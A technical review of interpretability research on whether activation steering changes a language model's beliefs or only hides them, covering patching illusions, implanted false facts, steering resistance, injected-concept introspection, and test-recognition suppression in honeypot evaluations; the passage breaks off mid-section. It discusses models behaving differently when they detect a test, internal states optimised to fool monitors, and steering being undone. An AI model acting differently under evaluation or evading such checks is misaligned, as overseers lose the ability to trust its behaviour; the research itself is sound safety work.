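A model has to track many hidden variables at once, and steering one of them is easier if the model stores them separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on text that combined five independent hidden processes into single tokens. Representing every combination of states would have taken 242 dimensions, compared with 10 for tracking each process separately. The transformers ended up using about 10 of their 120 dimensions, with an orthogonal subspace for each process. An edit confined to one of these subspaces would leave the linear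 readouts of the model's beliefs about the other four processes unchanged.

### Evidence from more natural text

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) moved from synthetic tokens towards real language. Jerpelea steered a Gemma model along one of eight unrelated directions while it wrote ordinary documents, switching to a neighbouring direction about every 20 tokens. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text alone. A linear readout from the transformer's activations matched the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.49 and identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew the steered Gemma model exactly.

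There is less evidence from large models trained on ordinary text. Sarfati and colleagues' curves for inferred averages are one example of an internal variable that encodes a belief, but they had to supply lists of numbers to find them. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B without knowing the hidden variables in advance and found 13 groups of directions whose activity looked like a mixture of a few extreme states. In 5 of them, the position within the mixture predicted next-token probabilities better than any single direction in the group. This was not true of any of the three random control groups. Only one of the 5, which seems to track grammatical person, also did well when Levinson steered with it. The steering evidence is weak because that group scored 0.42, while the best control group scored 0.36.

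Models can also fail to use distinctions that are unnecessary for predicting the next token. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained models on move sequences from the board game Othello and then fine-tuned them on small new tasks whose answers depended on the board. The models were more likely to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same legal moves. A model fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often produced one with some pieces wrong but the correct set of legal moves.

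This doesn't contradict the readouts from the residual stream, because a linear map can find information that a model doesn't use when learning something new. But we can't assume that a model distinguishes two situations wherever an ideal predictor would. If it never formed separate beliefs about them, there is no old belief that steering could leave unchanged.

### Steering as a change in the prior

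Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe steering itself as a change of belief. They treat a persona, such as a psychopathic one, as a hidden concept that the model considers more or less likely. By Bayes' rule,

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

Examples in the prompt are evidence, so they change the likelihood ratio. Steering changes the prior odds. The reasoning is that if a logistic classifier can read a concept from an activation along some direction, then adding m copies of that direction raises the log-odds by a fixed amount per copy, whatever the prompt contains. The full model is

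log-odds of the persona = am + b + γN^(1−α)

where m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples and b is the log-odds with neither. The researchers fit a, b, γ and α to data. With α between 0 and 1, each further example adds less than the one before.

They tested the formula on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two kinds of nihilism. Each question asked whether a given statement was something the model would say. Before it came up to 128 similar questions, already answered as the persona would answer them. The vectors were differences of means, with 29 strengths from −3 to 3. For each combination of strength and number of examples, the researchers averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 prompts, which gave 725 averages per persona and model for the four parameters to fit. They then predicted the averages for strengths they had left out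 of the fit:

| Model | Correlation with held-out averages | Correlation for the crossover point |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The correlation with held-out averages was also 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B. The crossover point is the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

N* = [−(am + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

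With the invented values a = γ = 1, b = −4 and α = 0.5, this is (4 − m)². The unsteered model crosses over after 16 examples. Steering towards the persona with m = 1 lowers that to 9, and steering away from it with m = −1 raises it to 25. On this account, a model steered against a persona can still adopt it, because the examples count as evidence and enough of them outweigh the vector.

The formula holds only for moderate steering strengths. When the researchers steered much harder, the probability of the persona's answer drifted to 50% even with many examples in the prompt. Steering had no clear effect in some models, such as phi-4-mini. The held-out strengths mostly lay between strengths used in the fit, so the high correlations show that the curves are smooth and have the predicted shape. These correlations don't test whether the formula works for new personas or kinds of question.

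The larger gap is that Bigelow and colleagues assume the probability of the persona's answer equals the model's belief in the persona. Any mechanism that added a constant to the log-odds of that answer would fit just as well, including one that acted after the model had estimated the persona and didn't change the estimate. A simple preference for "Yes" can't explain the results, because the persona's answer to half the statements was "No". But the data can't distinguish a changed prior from a changed rule for turning the same belief into an answer. They are good evidence about how the steered system's answers depend on m and N, but much weaker evidence about an internal variable.

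### The hiding argument

The worry that steering covers a belief instead of changing it rests on a short argument:

1. Tests fix a system's outputs on some inputs.
2. Many internal states give those outputs.
3. Some of these states leave the old belief intact.
4. So passing the tests doesn't show that the belief has changed.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a closely related result about whole models. Theorem 1 assumes that the evaluator sees behaviour in only finitely many interactions, that a model can respond to cues that indicate a test, and that there are two models that agree in all the tested interactions but differ elsewhere. It follows that no test restricted to those interactions can tell the two models apart. The proof is short because this conclusion follows almost entirely from the third assumption. Santos-Grueiro says that the theorem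 isn't a universal impossibility result, and that the problem arises only if nothing else constrains what the model does outside the tests.

In the case of steering, one of the two systems would have a vector that changed its belief, and the other would have a vector that only overrides its answers. The argument is valid if "show" means "prove". Each premise is also open to an objection about how much passing a test should persuade us.

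**Testing more outputs leaves fewer candidate internal states.** In the repeat-or-flip example, observing one more symbol reveals p if the steerer has edited only p. Shai and colleagues (2026) note that two contexts with the same optimal belief state lead to the same predictions about all future tokens. The converse also holds for the smallest model of a process, so different beliefs must eventually lead to different predictions.

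However, no one can run every test, and an edit makes the inference harder. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) examines when a model's outputs reveal its internal state. If the user can see all the text the model has processed, that text determines its state. If a system prompt is hidden from the user, more than one sequence of states can produce the same output. A steering vector is like a hidden prompt because it affects the state without appearing in the text.

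Santos-Grueiro observes that better benchmarks enlarge the tested set but never cover everything. The same paper gives a bound that is more useful in practice. Let I be the information, in nats, that the system's inputs carry about whether it is being tested or used, with the two equally likely. Then the overall probability of any action differs between testing and use by at most

√(2I)

If I is 0.005, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. Tests that closely resemble real use therefore limit how much a hidden belief can matter on average. But they don't rule out a large difference on rare inputs, which could matter most.

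For most target outputs, the dimension count guarantees a huge set of matching activations, but it doesn't show how often a steering method finds ones that preserve the old belief. Suppose half of a method's edits change the belief and always pass a certain test, while the other half only override the answer and pass 20% of the time. An edit that passes then has a 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 83% chance of having changed the belief. Passing a second, independent test with the same rates raises that to 96%. If the second test is nearly the same as the first, an edit that overrides one answer will probably override the other too, so the probability hardly changes. Passing is therefore evidence that the belief changed, but its strength depends on rates that the dimension count doesn't provide.

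**Steering methods favour some solutions over others.** The third premise is hard to deny, at least for late edits. An edit to layer 28 at the last position leaves the lower layers and all earlier positions unchanged. The prompt still contains whatever evidence led to the old belief, and later positions can attend to it. The model may even restore the old state within the same token. When Jerpelea steered at a single layer, later layers could undo the edit, so the final experiment steered at every layer from 12 to 23.

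A method might still rarely select states with the old belief. Training does favour some representations over others. In the 2026 study by Shai and colleagues, when the five processes depended on one another, the transformers still represented them separately at first, which reduced accuracy, and only gradually recovered the loss. But training can also favour keeping no more than the next token requires, as it did for the Othello models. Both results concern how weights develop during training, not how an optimiser chooses an activation.

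In the repeat-or-flip example, the chance of a 0 at the start of a pair doesn't depend on p, so a next-symbol target has no gradient with respect to p. If p has its own direction in the activation, plain gradient descent leaves it at its old value, and the optimiser's preference supports the hiding argument. Adding the difference of means between activations on "repeat" and "flip" sequences should change p if the model represents it at that layer, because p is the main thing that differs between the two groups. The objection is therefore a good one when the examples behind a vector differ in the belief itself, but not when the steerer has only matched the next output.

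## Interventions that work through unused pathways

An edit to a model's internal state can produce the target output through a part of the model that plays no role when the unedited model gives that output. The hiding argument requires only that such states exist, and research on patching shows how ordinary methods find them.

Patching is closely related to steering. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, a source and a base, and copies part of the source activation into the base run. To patch along one direction v of length 1, they replace the base activation h with

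h′ = h + (v · h_source − v · h) v

This is steering along v at a strength that depends on the two prompts. If the output changes to match the source prompt's output, people often conclude that the model uses v to carry whatever differs between the prompts.

### A patch through a dormant direction

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (a, b). Coordinate a is 1 when some feature is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer reads a. Later layers read b, which is 0 on every prompt. The source is (1, 0), the base is (−1, 0), and the patch is along v = (1, 1)/√2.

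The source has a component of 1/√2 along v and the base has −1/√2, so the difference is √2. Adding √2 v = (1, 1) to the base gives (0, 1). This raises coordinate b from 0 to 1, which changes the output.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls a direction like a "causally disconnected" and a direction like b "dormant". Patching along a, or copying the whole source activation, gives (1, 0), which leaves b at 0, so the output doesn't change. Patching along b changes nothing because b is 0 in both prompts. Patching along a mixture of the two works because a differs between the prompts and b affects the output.

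The gradient of the output points along *b*, and someone who optimises a steering vector can choose its length freely, so they don't need *a*. A difference-of-means vector would be (2, 0), which has no effect on the output in this example.

Staying near natural activations would rule out the spurious solution in this example, because the natural states are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and any state with b close to 0 has almost no effect. Searching only the main directions of natural variation, as Wurgaft and colleagues did, would also exclude b.

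### Names and facts in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave the milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use the signal to pick the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 lies between them but contributes very little.

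Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a direction by gradient descent. They looked for directions that would make the model prefer the repeated name when patched between prompts with the names in opposite orders. They searched the residual stream after layer 8 and the hidden layer of layer 8's feed-forward block. A matrix maps the hidden layer's 3,072 numbers to 768, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions.

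The unedited model favours the right name by about 3.5 logits on average, or odds of 33 to 1. A 100% reduction in this gap would leave it with no preference on average:

| What they patched | Reduction in the logit gap | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its null part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole feed-forward hidden layer | −8% | 0% |
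| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its null part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Every direction in the residual stream affected some later component, so the "null part" there is the part that has no effect on three of the name-picking heads.

In the feed-forward block, most of the effect depends on a component that the next matrix discards, and copying the whole hidden layer doesn't produce the effect at all. The two-coordinate example behaves the same way. The residual-stream direction, however, keeps most of its effect without its null part.

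Overfitting doesn't explain the feed-forward result, because the test prompts used different names and sentence templates from the training prompts. The researchers also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random matrices, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on anything the block learned.

They expect such directions to be common. Suppose the residual stream carries a feature past a feed-forward block that the model doesn't use for the task. The block's hidden layer will usually still reflect the feature, including in its null directions. Another direction in the hidden layer will write to the part of the residual stream that carries the feature. A patch can combine that direction with a null direction that reflects the feature.

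A naturalness check would catch this patch at the block's output but might miss it in the residual stream just after the block. Before the patch, the block's output hardly varied with the order of the names, but afterwards it varied strongly and in the opposite direction. In the residual stream, the patch writes to a direction that normally carries the name-order signal, so the stream's activation could look like that of a prompt with the names swapped. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream itself, since everything that earlier layers compute at that position passes through it.

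They found a similar pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction from a prompt about the Colosseum could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the null part of that direction.

Weight edits may work the same way. ROME, a method for changing a single fact, adds a rank-one matrix to the weights of one feed-forward block. Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME in layers 20 to 35 by editing activations along one direction. Without its null part, this approximation raised the false answer's probability by less than 0.1% of the possible increase. This could explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME works even in layers that don't appear to store the fact.

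### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call these results an interpretability illusion, because a successful patch suggests that the model uses a variable where it doesn't. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, agree that such directions will be common but reject the label. They regard the directions as facts about how networks represent information.

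Their main objection is that removing the null part is a poor test. In a small network from the original paper, an input x produces the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and the output 2h₂ + h₃ = x. The signal travels through h₃. Yet when they remove the null part of the h₃ direction, the patch keeps only 20% of its effect, so patching from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

The 20% figure depends on whether we rescale the vector after removing its null part. The remaining vector is (0, 0.4, 0.2), whose length is about 0.45. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 again. The spurious direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also keeps its full effect with rescaling, and it keeps 40% without it. With either convention, the test can't identify the spurious direction in a network whose output depends on only one hidden direction. This problem is less serious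 for GPT-2's feed-forward block, which can affect its output in 768 directions.

Distance from natural activations doesn't identify the spurious direction either. Natural activations in the small network lie on the line (t, 0, t). For the same two inputs, the h₃ patch gives (1, 0, 5), which is 2.83 from the line, and the spurious patch gives (3, 2, 1), which is 2.45 from it. Choosing the patch closer to the line would therefore select the spurious one. Requiring the state to lie exactly on the line would exclude both and leave (5, 0, 5), the activation the network computes for x = 5.

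Wu and colleagues also argue that flipping 4.2% of predictions amounts to finding nothing. They note that the logit measure would show a reduction of about 50% if the right answer's probability fell from 50.5% to 50.25%. The change in GPT-2 was much larger, since a 46.7% reduction in the average logit gap takes the odds from 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Wu and colleagues' criticism of the fact experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may only make the model return the source's answer.

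When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they got about the same flip rates, 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward block. The disagreement is mostly about how to interpret them. We can also describe the two-coordinate example using the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 as coordinates. Both then carry the feature, and their effects on the output cancel. Under this description, the patch changes one of two real signals and leaves the other unchanged.

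Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely, because it would require nearly exact cancellation in one unused block after another. The patched state is unnatural under both descriptions because it separates two quantities that normally change together.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

Edits often produce activations that don't occur naturally in the model. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines when this matters. For example, if the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. The paper measures such divergence in real models for three common methods, including one based on mean differences.

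A divergence is harmless to many claims if it lies in what is called the behavioural null space, the set of changes that leave the output the same for every activation under consideration. For example, the patched state (1, 0, 5) in the small network differs from the natural state (5, 0, 5) only in the first coordinate, which nothing reads. This change could still undermine a claim about the steps between the edit and the output.

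Harmful divergence activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural activations in that context. In one of their examples, four numbers feed three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers A if any unit is above zero, and B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations, and the difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5):

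| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Steering changes both B activations to A, but one of these changes works through u₃, which no natural activation uses. So even an ordinary difference of means can work through an unused pathway when the network is nonlinear. Restricting edits to the directions of natural variation wouldn't prevent this, because the edited state (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) differs from natural activations only in those directions. Its last coordinate, however, is outside their range of 0 to 1.

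Grant and colleagues then move the edited states to the nearest point on the line segment between the two natural A activations. This gives their average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are zero and the answer is B again. They conclude that the original effect came from leaving the natural range. However, the projection also undoes the edit that worked through u₁, a unit the network normally uses for A. Moving to either endpoint instead would give A through a normal unit. Requiring natural states rules out the spurious solution and keeps a genuine one here, but only if the set of natural states excludes the points between the two A activations.

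An edit that works through a hidden pathway can also produce unwanted behavior in contexts where it wasn't tested. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, and a number c from the context. The state that activates u₃ gives A when c is below 0.75 and C when c is above it. None of the four natural activations gives C until c exceeds 1.25. An edit tested only with c below 0.75 would therefore appear to work, but it would give C when c is between 0.75 and 1.25, where no natural activation does.

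### A penalty on divergence

Their remedy is a penalty called the counterfactual latent loss. Suppose a patch should produce a state in which one variable has the value u and another has the value w. The researcher collects natural activations with those values, averages them to get a target h_CL, and adds a multiple of this penalty to the DAS objective:

½ |h′ − h_CL|² − ½ cos(h′, h_CL)

The penalty measures distance from natural states that have the intended values. On an existing distributed alignment search (DAS) task with a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama, small amounts of the penalty reduced divergence without lowering accuracy.

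Another version of the penalty compares only the directions DAS identifies as relevant. On artificial data with ten classes, training with this penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance between edited and natural points from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. This distance is how far the edited points would have to move, on average, to match the natural ones. Patches trained with the penalty also worked better on groups of classes outside the training set.

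Grant and colleagues warn that reducing divergence doesn't guarantee that an edit avoids hidden pathways. Penalizing distance from the average natural activation can also push an edit toward the wrong answer. In their four-number example, the network classifies the average of the natural A activations as B, so a strong penalty would pull the edit away from A. A penalty based on the nearest natural activation, or on a fitted curve, would avoid this problem.

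### When the edit can be arbitrarily complicated

A steering vector makes the same simple change every time. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies far more flexible edits, which researchers can use to test whether a network implements a given algorithm. An alignment map is an invertible function that rewrites a hidden state in new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold a variable of the algorithm. The researcher swaps those coordinates between two runs, converts the result back and lets the network finish. The algorithm matches the network if both give the same answer after the same swap. In standard distributed alignment search (DAS), the alignment map must be a rotation.

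Their Theorem 1 shows that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs give different hidden states at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that makes it the clear winner.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign one to each of the algorithm's variables and leave at least one spare in each layer.
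- The network solves the task.

The proof in effect builds a look-up table. Because the natural hidden states are countable, the map can give each one a code in which any single coordinate identifies the whole state. After a swap, the coordinates still determine what the algorithm would answer. The inverse map then sends that combination of coordinates to an unused hidden state that makes the network give this answer. There are always enough unused states because uncountably many hidden states share each answer, so the proof relies on the non-uniqueness of the inverse problem.

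Every new state a swap creates in this construction lies outside the set the network reaches without an edit at that layer. Banning such states would block the proof, but requiring them to be close to natural ones would not. If an ordinary prompt gives an answer by a clear margin, all of the uncountably many states close enough to its activation give the same answer. For edits at a single layer, the map could therefore send every swapped combination to a state next to a natural one with the right answer, and the edited states would look natural even though the map was still a look-up table.

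The theorem doesn't establish whether anyone could learn such a map from data. Sutter and colleagues tested this on a small network. It received four vectors and had to decide whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" were both true or both false. With rotations, the network matched algorithms that compute these equalities much less closely in the third layer than in earlier ones. With a flexible nonlinear map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, and even a network with random weights reached a match of over 80%. The random network can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and the map itself must have supplied much of the computation.

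One algorithm, which stored the first vector, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. When the researchers trained the nonlinear map on only 1,000 examples, it exceeded 99% on those examples. They infer that the map lacked the capacity to fit the full training set of 1.28 million.

They also used the name task with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, the order of the names. Nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. The maps also aligned it, less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

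In these tests, the training and test sentences differed but could share names. When Sutter and colleagues tested on entirely new names, they could no longer find a match for the random 410-million-parameter model, which showed that its earlier match was spurious. The trained model still matched perfectly with a nonlinear map and fairly well with a rotation.

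## Tests of whether steering changes or hides a disposition

Once an edit produces the target output, researchers can test behavior that the target didn't specify. They can ask indirect questions, argue against the new answer, let the reply run on, ask the model whether anyone has altered its activations, or switch the vector off. These checks bear on different claims about what the edit changed. Much of the evidence comes from prompting or training, and applies only partly to steering.

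### Indirect questions, challenges and probes

The most detailed tests of a changed belief come from research on implanting false facts. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make models believe, for example, that cakes usually bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. They compared three methods, mostly with Llama 3.3 70B:

- **Prompting** puts a persuasive description of the false fact in the system prompt. A Claude model wrote 20 versions for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one.
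- **Weight editing** changes the weights directly so that a subject leads to a new answer. The researchers used a method called AlphaEdit.
- **Training on synthetic documents** continues the model's training on 40,000 generated texts that treat the fact as true, such as news articles and textbooks, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents.

None of these is activation steering. Prompting is the closest, because it changes the activations and leaves the weights alone.

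The 24 false facts ranged from plausible news events dated after the model's training data ended to "egregious" claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. To test whether the model used a fact indirectly, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each reply fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous replies. Prompted models and models trained on documents both used most of the false facts, apart from the egregious ones, whereas AlphaEdit mostly failed.

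The researchers then told a model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often stopped asserting the fact. Models trained on documents usually kept asserting it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. In Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning (up to 1,200 tokens) made almost no difference to beliefs implanted by training.

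Prompting therefore passed the indirect tests and failed the challenges, so a shallow change can look deep when it is tested with only a few follow-up questions. But a steering vector might not fail in the same way. A system prompt is a claim that a model can weigh against other claims, and a genuine believer might also give up a poorly supported claim after hearing good objections. A steering vector is applied at every token and adds no statement to the conversation that the model could reject. The comparison of these three methods doesn't show whether steered answers survive a debate.

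Slocum and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the models' internal states to separate true from false statements of general knowledge, then applied it to the implanted facts. After either prompting or document training, the probe usually classified the false version as true and the original fact as false. Yet many of the prompted models abandoned the false version in the debates, so a model may not go on defending a statement even when the probe classifies it as true.

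A stricter probe gave a different result. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts that they had not implanted, and trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics to classify the remaining one. The probes classified most implanted falsehoods as false. Among facts implanted by document training, they failed to do so for all the events after the training data ended and for three of the five earlier news events. However, a probe can separate implanted facts from real ones without detecting disbelief. One of these probes relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems, and the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, so the probe may have picked up traces of the documents' style. People can also optimise an internal state to satisfy a monitor that reads it, which would make a favourable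 reading weaker evidence.

Document training changes the model's weights, so its results concern the disposition of the unsteered model. That disposition still varied with the question. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

### Recovery during a reply

Some steered models return to the original question in the middle of a reply, while the vector is still on. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain 38 everyday topics while steering them towards something unrelated. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability, using a vector that promoted human body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again.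 Its second explanation was mostly correct but still mentioned Snell's law, from optics.

The vectors were directions from a sparse autoencoder, added at every generated token. The researchers adjusted each one so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance, versus about 90 without steering. A judge model split replies at phrases such as "wait, that's not right" and scored each attempt. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies and improved in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in fewer than 1%. None of 7,892 unsteered replies contained a restart, so steering caused the restarts, at least indirectly.

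The model may, however, be detecting the off-topic text rather than the vector. When the researchers gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic reply, it corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those corrections succeeded. The steered model corrected itself only 2% to 3% of the time, and about half of those corrections succeeded. Off-topic text alone can therefore prompt a correction, and the vector makes a correction less likely.

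The improvement after the restart is harder to explain from the text alone. Relative to replies without such a passage, text after a natural correction improved 2.1 times as much as continuations of a matched on-topic passage under the same steering. If recent on-topic words were the whole cause, any on-topic passage of the same length should help equally. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that these words explain roughly half of the quality after a correction.

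They also found 26 autoencoder directions whose activity differed between replies that matched their questions and replies shuffled among questions. Setting these directions to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of replies and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing random directions gave no reduction. The 26 directions therefore contribute to the restarts, but most restarts still happened when they were set to zero. An instruction to get back on track after going off-topic had a larger effect, raising restarts to 31.7% and successful recoveries to 14.8%. About half of the restarts succeeded both with and without the instruction.

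These experiments show that a steered model's reply can open as the steerer wanted and then depart from it. They don't show that an old belief survived the edit, because the vector changed the topic and the model could still draw on the question in the prompt at later positions. The low recovery rates also don't show that 96% of replies stayed off-topic, because the judge counted only recoveries that a model announced.

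The same recovery could undo steering added for safety, and scoring only the first sentence of a reply would miss the recovery.

### Reports of injected concepts

Another check is whether the model can report the edit. If it can, the steered state contains information about the edit that may not show up in a matched answer to another question, and the model could behave differently because of it.

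In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether several Claude models could detect a concept injected into their activations. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about" that word and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added the resulting vector to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model replied coherently, said yes, named the concept, and reported the injection before using the word. The last condition excludes trials where the model could have inferred the concept from its own text.

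Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at a suitable strength and the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported one, which puts the false-alarm rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. The 20% figure is somewhat inflated because Lindsey chose the layer and strength after trying many. It also comes from only about ten successes across 50 concepts.

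A general tendency to say yes doesn't explain the result, because the same vectors didn't increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no". The model reported random vectors only when they were much longer, and even then in only 9 of 100 trials. The wording of the question mattered a great deal, however. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested the model had recognised the concept.

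A vector can affect a reply even when the model denies detecting it. With a vector for "ocean", one reply read, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The vector had changed the reply's content but not its answer to the question about injection.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" as the model's reply. The model called the word an accident when asked about it. When Lindsey also injected a "bread" vector into the activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Editing earlier activations can therefore change a later answer about what the model meant to say, which editing only one output's logits couldn't do. This is evidence that steering changed an internal variable, though the variable may be how relevant bread seemed to the conversation rather than a record of an intention.

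Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a clearer difference between internal state and output in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They injected concepts into the model's earlier context, then asked about them. The model normally denied any injection, but the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to activations at intermediate layers, showed clear signs of detection that weakened in the final layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, correct detections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

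The document also helped the model identify which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. The information its answers carried about the concept rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, out of a maximum of about 3.2 bits for nine equally likely concepts. A general increase in "yes" answers wouldn't have caused this rise, so the default answer had hidden information about the edit that a different prompt could bring out. This supports the possibility raised by the hiding argument, but the hidden information was about the injection itself, not an old belief that steering was meant to change.

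Training can make such reports far more reliable. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to detect vectors for 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The best model detected 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of the concepts, and none of the seven gave false alarms on unedited inputs. The researchers then asked whether the trained models could resist steering. They used 150 factual questions and vectors that pushed towards a particular wrong answer:

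| Model | Injections detected before training | After training | Steered to the wrong answer before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

The models became easier to steer after learning to report steering, partly because they stayed coherent. At the greatest steering strength, 55% of the original Qwen 32B model's replies were incoherent and so couldn't count as the intended wrong answer, while the trained model kept writing clearly and gave that answer more often. The training rewarded reporting steering but never resisting it. It also damaged other abilities, and Gemma's score on the MMLU exam benchmark fell from 73.9% to 51.1%. The results show that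 a model can report steering without counteracting it, but they don't show that a model trained to do both would fail.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa also give a formula for how easy a vector should be to detect. If natural activations have covariance Σ, an ideal detector that knows v and the usual activation for the prompt has a signal-to-noise ratio of

α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Suppose v has length 1 and α is 2. The edit then shifts activations along v by 2 standard deviations if their natural standard deviation in that direction is 1, and by 20 if it is 0.1. Adding a null direction along which natural activations hardly vary would leave the output unchanged but make the edit much easier to detect.

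The trained detector was more selective than this ideal one. In Gemma, it detected 91% of vectors from a logistic-regression probe but only 1% of vectors from PCA. The average cosine with the difference-of-means vectors used in training was 0.86 for the probe vectors and 0.29 for the PCA vectors. All of these vectors had the same length. The detector caught no random vectors, but the model had been trained to dismiss them, so this result is only weak evidence of what is detectable in principle.

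### Suppressing the recognition of a test

A researcher can also steer against a belief and see whether behaviour appears that the belief had been suppressing. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes such experiments on the 2025 model, using "honeypot" scenarios that tempt it to do something unethical, such as deleting files that would reveal misconduct. In 100 of these scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action, but it said more than 80% of the time that the situation looked like a test.

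The researchers steered against 14 directions, one at a time and at every token. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder and had labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four were differences between pairs of prompts, such as a prompt that introduced a fictional scenario and a prompt that introduced a real one.

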